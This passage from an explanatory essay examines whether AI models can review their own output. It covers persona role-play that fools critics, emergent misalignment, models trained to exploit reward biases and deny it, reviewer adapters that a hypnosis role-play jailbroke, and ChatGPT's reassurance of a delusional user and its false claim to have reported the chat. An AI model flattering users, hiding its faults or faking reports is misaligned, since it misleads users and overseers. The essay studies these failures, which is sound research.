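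The judges could follow a strange policy if it was unrelated to their training. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them sorted a set of sports-related texts perfectly. When the researchers kept the altered safety policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. They evidently understood the policies, but went back to the standards they had learned in training when they saw the word "safe".

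For the swindler, this suggests that explaining the advice will work better than redefining harm. "The user wants the aunt's savings, and these calls are her main contact with her sister" gives the critic more information about the text, while "This website allows crime fiction" requires it to apply a different standard, which it may ignore. A critic that resists a publisher's policy may also resist the persona's claim that loyalty to a role makes fraud acceptable. Neutral labels would make the critic more likely to follow the publisher's policy, but perhaps also easier for the persona to persuade.

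### Fiction, intent and harmless exceptions

*YouthSafe* (2025), a study of chatbot safety for young people, shows that a critic can flag harmless dialogue and miss real risks. Its safeguard model sometimes mistook fictional dialogue for real danger, and it flagged one harmless role-play that contained the words "victims" and "murder". In another conversation, it missed a chatbot's subtle influence on a young user's decision.

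A critic like that might stop a theatrical swindler who boasts about his victims but approve a businesslike one who suggests handling the aunt's letters, even though the businesslike one is more useful to a real thief.

A critic that doesn't know the intent behind the advice makes a different kind of error. A social worker might advise the family to keep the aunt's calls with her sister short because the sister has been persuading her to hand over money, or a bank might want examples of financial abuse to train its staff. A critic that sees only the advice can't distinguish these cases from the swindler's. Showing it the original conversation might make the intent clear, but would also expose it to the swindler role-play.

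A short factual note could give the critic the context without the role-play. For example, it could mention that the user asked for a scene in a crime novel and that the scene explains how to take control of a relative's money. If the model writes the note while still playing the swindler, it may describe the plan as help with an elderly relative's paperwork, and the critic will then judge the persona's account of what happened.

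The note can't establish whether the user is writing a novel, so it helps to ask the critic separately whether the advice would work on a real person and whether there is a good reason to provide it. The critic can answer the first question from the request and the advice, because the plan would work just as well on an aunt outside the story. The second depends on facts about the user that neither the swindler nor an outside critic can check.

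## When the character is trained into the weights

An outside critic can judge the swindler's plan soundly because the swindler exists only in the original conversation. Suppose instead that a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of answers like his, without telling it to play anyone. If a user pastes the advice about the aunt into a new chat, there is no persona instruction to remove, and the model that reads the advice has the same altered weights as the model that wrote it.

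In Bayesian terms, starting a new conversation discards the evidence in the prompt and returns the model to its prior, which doesn't help if fine-tuning has shifted that prior towards a swindler persona.

### A narrow habit that spreads

Fine-tuning can change a model's character by accident, through emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that first revealed this, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Under the persona account of Marks and colleagues, the training strengthens malicious traits in general because someone who plants security flaws is probably malicious in other ways too.

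Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They fine-tuned models on narrow bad datasets, in 12 combinations of model and data, and gave each one 822 prompts that could plausibly get an evil answer. Using the model's activations before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. Closer prompts tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. They report the layer with the strongest correlation, which makes the effect look larger, but the pattern appeared across many layers. Models that were only instructed to adopt a persona showed no such trend.

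If Li and colleagues are right, a model trained to be a swindler may show that character less in some reviews than in others. A request to rate a text for harm might differ enough from the training data that the model would judge the text well. But this is a guess, because the prompts in their study came from ordinary chatbot use.

Further training does not always remove the character. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when the prompt resembled the code training. Mixing good data with the insecure code had a similar result. When insecure code made up 90% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 25% of the time when a system message asked for the answer as a Python string.

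A new conversation might restore sound judgement in such a model by removing the cue, but the text under review can bring the cue back. The model has to read the insecure code to judge it, and that code may be what elicits the bad character.

### Asking a model what it has become

The simplest way to check whether a model's character has changed is to ask it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tried this with GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned each model on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to realign it with correct answers or secure code.

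The models rated themselves in four ways, without seeing examples of their own behaviour. They chose between two labels such as "harmless" and "harmful", placed themselves on a scale, and gave a number. They also answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the labels. To measure actual harmfulness, the researchers collected ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and had GPT-4.1 score the worst of the ten. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original models scored close to zero.

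| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that a model's self-ratings can give useful information about its safety, though not enough to rely on alone.

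The second row shows why. Retraining on correct trivia lowered the self-ratings much more than the measured harm, mainly because of the smaller models. Full-size GPT-4.1's measured harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, which leaves an average of about 0.55 for mini and nano. Their self-ratings averaged at most 0.21. Some of this gap may come from scoring only the worst of ten answers, since a model that is usually harmless could accurately rate itself that way and still score badly. But a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

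It is also unclear whether the models' self-descriptions came from any examination of their own state. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may simply teach a model to describe itself as misaligned. A model playing a swindler could likewise call itself a crook because the character would say that.

### "I am harmful" and "that answer was harmful"

A model that describes itself as misaligned may still judge one of its harmful answers to be sound. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested both general self-description and judgement of particular answers. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted it better.

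Models trained on bad financial, medical or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, even though they also gave many harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent personas and the second inverted personas. On a graded scale, the inverted models rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original Qwen. This is consistent with GPT-4.1's self-ratings after training on insecure code.

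The researchers then showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to have written. The financial-advice model claimed 99% of its most harmful answers, while the insecure-code model claimed only 14%. The alternative was always harmless if the real answer was harmful, and harmful if it was harmless, so a model could choose without recognising its own text, by picking whichever answer suited the kind of AI it claimed to be. The financial-advice model did no better than chance at claiming its own harmless answers, as one would expect if it were choosing this way. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division into two groups, though less sharply.

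Another test was closer to a fresh-context review. In a new prompt, each model was shown its own answer, told that it had written it, and asked what harm score from 1 to 5 an independent evaluator would give. All the models scored harmful answers too low and harmless ones too high. Those that described themselves as misaligned were no better at this than those that didn't.

The models made the same errors when they rated one another's answers, so self-attribution bias is an unlikely cause. A warped character might be the cause, since a malicious reviewer could treat harmful advice as normal. But an unsure rater that stays near the middle of the scale would make the same errors, and Weckauff and colleagues say they can't distinguish the two explanations with their data. Either way, a model's recognition that it was harmful in general did not help it judge a particular answer.

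### Adding an honest reviewer to the model

Since a new conversation leaves the weights as they are, some researchers change the weights for the review. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, use a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that software can switch on and off. Where a layer of the original model computes Wx from its input x, the same layer with the adapter computes

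Wx + BAx.

Training adjusts the small matrices A and B and leaves W alone. With the adapter off, the original model is unchanged. The review proceeds as follows:

1. The model answers the user with the adapter off.
2. The software replaces the marker that ends the assistant's turn with a special token, which reopens the turn.
3. It switches the adapter on and adds a short text that directs the review, for example a first-person statement that the model should now be honest about anything it did wrong.
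4. The model, now writing as the "honest persona", reviews the answer and ends with a verdict of pass or fail.
5. The software deletes the review from the history before the conversation continues.

To train the adapter, Dietz and colleagues needed reviews that included information an outsider could not get from the answer alone. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tasks with two system prompts each, one neutral and one meant to bring out a fault such as flattery. The model answered each task under both prompts. Claude then compared the answers, knowing which prompt had produced each, and wrote the reviews used to train the honest persona.

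The method was tested on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic designed as an auditing exercise. This model exploits invented biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a supposed preference for mentioning the populations of countries, and was trained to deny doing so. Because the biases are fictional, an outside reviewer has no reason to suspect them. Half of the answers in the test exploited a bias.

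| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The 96% is for the best of several wordings of the review instructions, and the researchers trained each version only once. A version trained without any topics related to this kind of exploit also reached 96.0%, so the honest persona had learned more than a list of faults to look for.

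Dietz and colleagues attribute this success partly to the honest persona's access to the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. The best version is weak evidence for this because its adapter is active while the model rereads the whole conversation, which makes the activations slightly different from those that produced the answer. A variant that kept the original activations scored only 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data.

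The honest persona may also be imitating what an outside reviewer would infer from the text, since it learned from another model's reviews. To estimate how much this matters, Dietz and colleagues mismatched system prompts and answers. A Gemma model trained on its own answers lost 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. A Gemma model trained and tested on Qwen's answers lost 4.5 points, and it couldn't have been drawing on its own reasoning because it hadn't written those answers. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to real self-knowledge, which would make self-knowledge and imitation about equally influential, but they describe the estimate as approximate.

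They also tried to jailbreak the model, partly with role-play. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the honest persona never passed a harmful answer. When an automated attacker targeted the review as well, it succeeded after about four attempts on average, mostly with a role-play about hypnosis. Starting the review with a sentence in which the model states that it is being jailbroken protected Qwen3-32B through 50 further attempts, but made no difference to Gemma 3 27B. So a character in the conversation can still get a harmful answer past a reviewer trained into the weights, at least when the attacker knows about the reviewer.

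Some of the reviews resemble the excuses in MD-Trace. In these, the honest persona correctly described the exploit, argued that it was legitimate in this case, and gave a passing verdict. A developer who read only the verdict would miss the description of the exploit.

### Reporting a habit instead of reviewing an answer

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, also add an adapter, but use it to ask what a model learned in fine-tuning. Their adapter, called SAR, is specific to one model and needs that model's fine-tuning data. They first take the difference between the model's average activations on that data and on neutral prompts, much as researchers do for persona vectors. They then train the adapter to answer general questions about the model's behaviour, with a penalty of

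max(0, η − cos(h, v)),

where h is the activation during the answer and v is the direction they found. The penalty disappears once the cosine similarity between the two reaches η, which they set at 0.2. In effect, training keeps the learned behaviour active inside the model while it describes itself. A further term discourages it from performing the behaviour instead of describing it.

One of the models had learned to give harmful advice, such as putting poison in fish recipes, when a prompt mentioned the sea. It never reported this correctly without the adapter, but with the adapter it said in one reply that it liked "adding a dash of danger" to its answers. Across eight models, at least one of five replies named the target behaviour for 66% of the questions. However, 29% of all replies described a behaviour that the model didn't have, so an auditor would need to check each report against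 what the model does.

In July 2026, Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with Split Personality Training on a model that switches to French when the prompt contains a rare token. SAR identified the behaviour for 90 of 100 questions, and Split Personality Training for 44. When they counted only replies that mentioned French or France, the totals fell to 85 and 0.

They call the comparison preliminary, and it favours SAR. SAR was trained on the French data, whereas the honest persona was trained on general examples of misconduct. The questions also didn't contain the token, so nearly all the answers the honest persona reviewed would have been in English, which gave it little chance to catch the model switching languages. SAR looks better suited to finding out how training has changed a model, and Split Personality Training to finding out what the model did in a particular answer.

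### Confessions

In OpenAI's method, the same weights produce both the answer and the honest report on it. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) describes training models to write a separate confession after the main answer. According to Dietz and colleagues, the reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task. Because the rewards are separate, a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it. If admitting a fault lowered the answer's score, training would teach the model to hide its faults.

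Dietz and colleagues report that the method had low false-negative rates (the models seldom failed to report misbehaviour), but a model that confessed to everything would also have a low rate. The reward also depends on someone being able to tell honest confessions from false ones, which is hardest for faults only the model knows about.

Dietz and colleagues object that training the main weights to confess could make the model worse at its ordinary work, whereas an adapter can't, because it is off while the model answers. Sharing weights may also be a disadvantage if someone fine-tunes the model later. The inverted personas gave harmful answers and still called themselves aligned, so a fine-tuned model could perhaps lose its good behaviour without its confessions reflecting the change.

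### What a trained reviewer adds

A fresh context removes a bad influence in the prompt, but it doesn't make the reviewer more knowledgeable or honest. In the auditing exercise, the model had learned about its biases and been trained to deny them, so it would probably have denied them in a new chat too. Ordinary Llama hadn't been trained to deny the biases, but it had no knowledge of them to report. The honest persona did well because it had the model's knowledge and was trained to disclose it.

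That knowledge seems to be more in the weights than in the conversation. When Dietz and colleagues switched on the honest persona in an empty chat and asked about its habits in other languages, the habits it reported included asking for tips when it wrote in German.

Anyone who knows what the user asked for can see the harm in the advice about the aunt, so that case doesn't require this kind of reviewer. A trained reviewer would be more useful for a financial chatbot fine-tuned to favour products that pay its owner a commission. Each recommendation might look reasonable to an outside critic, and the model might be the only source able to reveal the pattern. Even then, the reviewer can report only what the model encodes. The honest persona was poor at detecting invented statistics unless its training had covered them, and Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model can make up a figure without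 representing it as false.

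## Cases from deployed chatbots asked to check themselves

Most chatbot users have no adapter to switch on and no separate critic checking the conversation. If they start to doubt what the chatbot has told them, the obvious step is to ask it. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had founded a recruiting business, asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in the spring of 2025.

### More than fifty reality checks

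The count comes from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which Brooks's lawyers wrote for his lawsuit against OpenAI. It gives only Brooks's side of the case, but it reproduces several of ChatGPT's messages with their dates and times. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), filed in February, lists the suit in a coordinated proceeding with others against OpenAI.

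In May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next few weeks, ChatGPT told him that his ideas about numbers that change over time might amount to a new layer of mathematics. It named the theory, reported that its simulations had worked, and said the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days. He also sent warnings, which ChatGPT had helped him draft, to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others.

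Brooks asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion of his ideas and whether he sounded delusional. "Not even remotely crazy," it replied. The question was partly about Brooks himself, so the reply could be read as tact. After the claim about encryption, he asked about the chatbot's own output, and whether it was "stuck in some role playing loop" that existed only in their conversation. ChatGPT answered that it was not role-playing and that he was not hallucinating.

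To support this, ChatGPT cited the encryption keys Brooks had cracked, the code he had written and the late nights he had spent testing it. It even treated his struggle as proof that the work was real. But its evidence came from the same conversation he was asking about, and included results ChatGPT had vouched for.

On 19 May, Brooks mentioned that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT correctly listed what might worry an outsider, including the talk of a "Theory of Everything" and the days of barely sleeping, but dismissed these signs on the grounds that his brother hadn't been there for the whole process and didn't know what ChatGPT knew. The villains in MD-Trace often did something similar in their reasoning traces, stating the harm and then explaining it away.

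Within a single chat, each reassurance became part of the text ChatGPT read before giving the next, so the 50 reassurances were not independent opinions.

### What changed when he asked Gemini

Brooks eventually described his discoveries to Google's chatbot, Gemini. It put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)", and he began to break free of the delusion.

This is a natural experiment of sorts, a comparison that varies something of interest although nobody designed it. However, Brooks varied two things at once.

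| Chatbot | With the long history | With a short description |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Reassured him more than 50 times | No result |
| Gemini | No result | Gave odds close to zero |

Gemini may have judged better because it was a different model, or because it hadn't spent weeks helping to build the theory. The short description may also have helped, since a claim to have broken the world's encryption looks much less plausible in two sentences than at the end of a million words. Brooks might also have worded the question more sceptically.

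The case also differs from the swindler's because nobody told ChatGPT to play a character. Its behaviour developed gradually, alongside much flattery, which is closer to the drift away from the Assistant that Lu and colleagues observed in simulated conversations. Brooks also mostly wanted to know whether something was true, whereas the user in the aunt's case asks whether advice was acceptable. A model might misjudge a mathematical theory simply because it can't do the mathematics, though Gemini's answer suggests that doubting this theory didn't require much mathematics.

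### Giving the history to other models

Researchers can fill in the empty cells of that table only by giving one model's conversation history to another. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) did this with an escalating delusional conversation at three lengths. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London invented the user, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. Five models answered the same clinically worrying messages, and human raters scored the replies for risk and safety.

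GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave high-risk replies, which tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave much safer replies, and the same history made them intervene more strongly.

The first group includes a later version of Gemini, the chatbot that helped Brooks. That version did badly when it had a long delusional history to read, so Gemini probably helped him partly because it had not seen his history, and not only because it was a better model. The model also matters, because GPT-5.2 Instant handled a history that GPT-4o did not. Models seem to differ in whether they treat a long run of delusional messages as evidence that the assistant is a partner in the project or that the user is unwell.

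Stanford University's *DelusionEval* replays 589 real conversation histories, rather than an invented one, to a range of models. The histories come from 18 people who reported psychological harm. Some delusion-linked behaviours are less common in larger and more recent models, but the rates remain high, and neither newer models nor longer reasoning brought consistent improvement. After a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised that rate to 41.1%. This is the clearer evidence about the effect of context, because the added messages were the only difference.

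Both studies score a model's next reply to a vulnerable user, which may not assess what the chatbot said earlier. They also give each model a conversation history that it mostly didn't write. In the controlled comparisons of old and new conversations, models were often less lenient towards text they hadn't written, so these tests may understate how firmly ChatGPT would defend its own claims.

### An admission that also agreed with the user

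After Gemini's answer, Brooks confronted ChatGPT. At first it defended the theory. After a long exchange, it admitted that it had reinforced a false narrative in a feedback loop and added, "I didn't break it when I should have."

This may be the sound verdict Brooks had been asking for all along, in which case ChatGPT could judge its output correctly if he pressed hard enough. But ChatGPT may simply have agreed with him both times, telling him the theory was real while he hoped it was and that it wasn't once he was sure of that. Shanahan and colleagues' dishonest car dealer behaves the same way.

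ChatGPT's style hardly changed, which favours the second reading. On 24 May, it was telling Brooks that he had come through a "trial by fire" and survived the lie, in much the same grand tone it had used to praise his discovery.

After admitting one falsehood, ChatGPT told Brooks another that he wanted to hear. He asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, and it claimed to have done so. When he asked for proof, it described several critical flags and a forthcoming human review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript, found these claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to report conversations. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

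If a chatbot's verdict follows the user's opinion, the user learns nothing from it. Brooks could have checked for this by asking about the theory in two new chats, once as a believer and once as a sceptic.

### The critic that nobody was listening to

Adler also ran ChatGPT's messages through OpenAI's safety classifiers, automated tools that label text for particular behaviours and so amount to a separate critic. In one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, they flagged 83.2% of the messages for over-validating Brooks, 85.9% for unwavering agreement and 90.9% for affirming his uniqueness. Tech Justice Law Project reproduces a chart of these results.

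While ChatGPT was reassuring Brooks that all was well, a tool from the same company could have flagged most of what it wrote. Adler told Nolan that the signal was not connected to the rest of the safety system. Connecting an outside critic was a bigger problem in this case than building one.

The percentages come from a single conversation, and Adler notes that the rate varied between conversations. The classifiers also flag flattery and agreement rather than falsehood, so they would flag a chatbot that praised a sound proof at every step. A high rate means little without the rate in ordinary chats for comparison.

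Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found something similar on a larger scale. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, and used a language model to label them. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy. The model's labels agreed moderately with those of human annotators (κ = 0.57), about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (κ = 0.61). The similar percentages suggest that Brooks's chatbot was typical of those in harmful conversations. Because the sample included only users who reported harm, the study can't show how much less flattery other users receive.

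In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore also says that these chatbots often dismiss contrary evidence and recast delusional thoughts in a positive light. ChatGPT did both in its reply about the worried brother.

### Grok's apology

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, took on a much more obvious character. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days later, an apology for its "horrific behavior" appeared on the same account.

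The apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) comes from the company rather than from Grok. It refers to "our intent" for Grok and to an investigation that "we" carried out. It is therefore no evidence of what Grok would have said about its posts once it was back to normal.

xAI's explanation is more useful. It blamed an update to software upstream of the chatbot, which it called independent of the underlying language model. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes, the update had brought back outdated instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok became susceptible to those posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. The company had given a similar explanation that May, when Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's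 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI attributed those replies to an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

Musk's remarks seem to conflict with this. On 12 July, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level, meaning the large model the chatbot is built on. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* quotes the post.

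The difference matters for self-critique because a new conversation would remove the instructions but not a fault in the weights. Both accounts could be partly right, since the instructions may have brought out a character the model learned in training.

### New chats that aren't fresh

Removing the instructions did not entirely get rid of the earlier Grok's character, which reached a different model in a new conversation through a search engine. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme and gave undesirable answers. Willison (2025), in *15th July 2025*, quotes xAI's explanation and its remedy, a new line in the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

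Brooks might have had a similar problem if he had opened a new ChatGPT chat. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a memory feature that lets ChatGPT draw on what it has recorded about a user in earlier conversations, and Tech Justice Law Project says it was on by default. With memory on, the software can put parts of the old history into a new chat's prompt, so the new chat is not a fresh context. Gemini, by contrast, had only the information Brooks gave it.

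Users sometimes carry a character into new conversations on purpose. One person in Moore and colleagues' sample, who had role-played repeatedly, asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several new conversations and kept refining it. Someone who asked for a review in one of those chats would be asking the character again.

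### Later cases and what the companies have changed

Similar reports continued in 2026. *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit filed in San Francisco that April, alleges that GPT-4o persuaded a 53-year-old entrepreneur that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. As with Brooks, people close to him noticed that something was wrong. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, by López González, describes a chatbot that told a woman who hoped to resurrect her dead brother digitally, "You're not crazy." These cases add to the evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions, but they are weaker evidence about self-critique, which depends on what a chatbot does when asked to check itself.

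OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards on sensitive topics. It said ChatGPT now directs people in distress to professional help and encourages breaks during long sessions. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, warns that companies have an interest in publishing favourable results about their own products. Outside tests are therefore better evidence here.

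One such test, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. The results differed considerably when the researchers tested the same models through the API, which most automated tests use, so replay studies may misjudge what users see. Twenty turns is also short compared with a conversation of more than 200 replies, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats.

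Breaks and referrals may protect a user without making the chatbot better at judging what it has said. Adler's proposal that chatbots nudge people to end long sessions early and start new ones addresses that problem more directly. A user like Brooks would then have a reviewer less likely to defend the earlier output, provided the new session didn't carry over memory of the old one.
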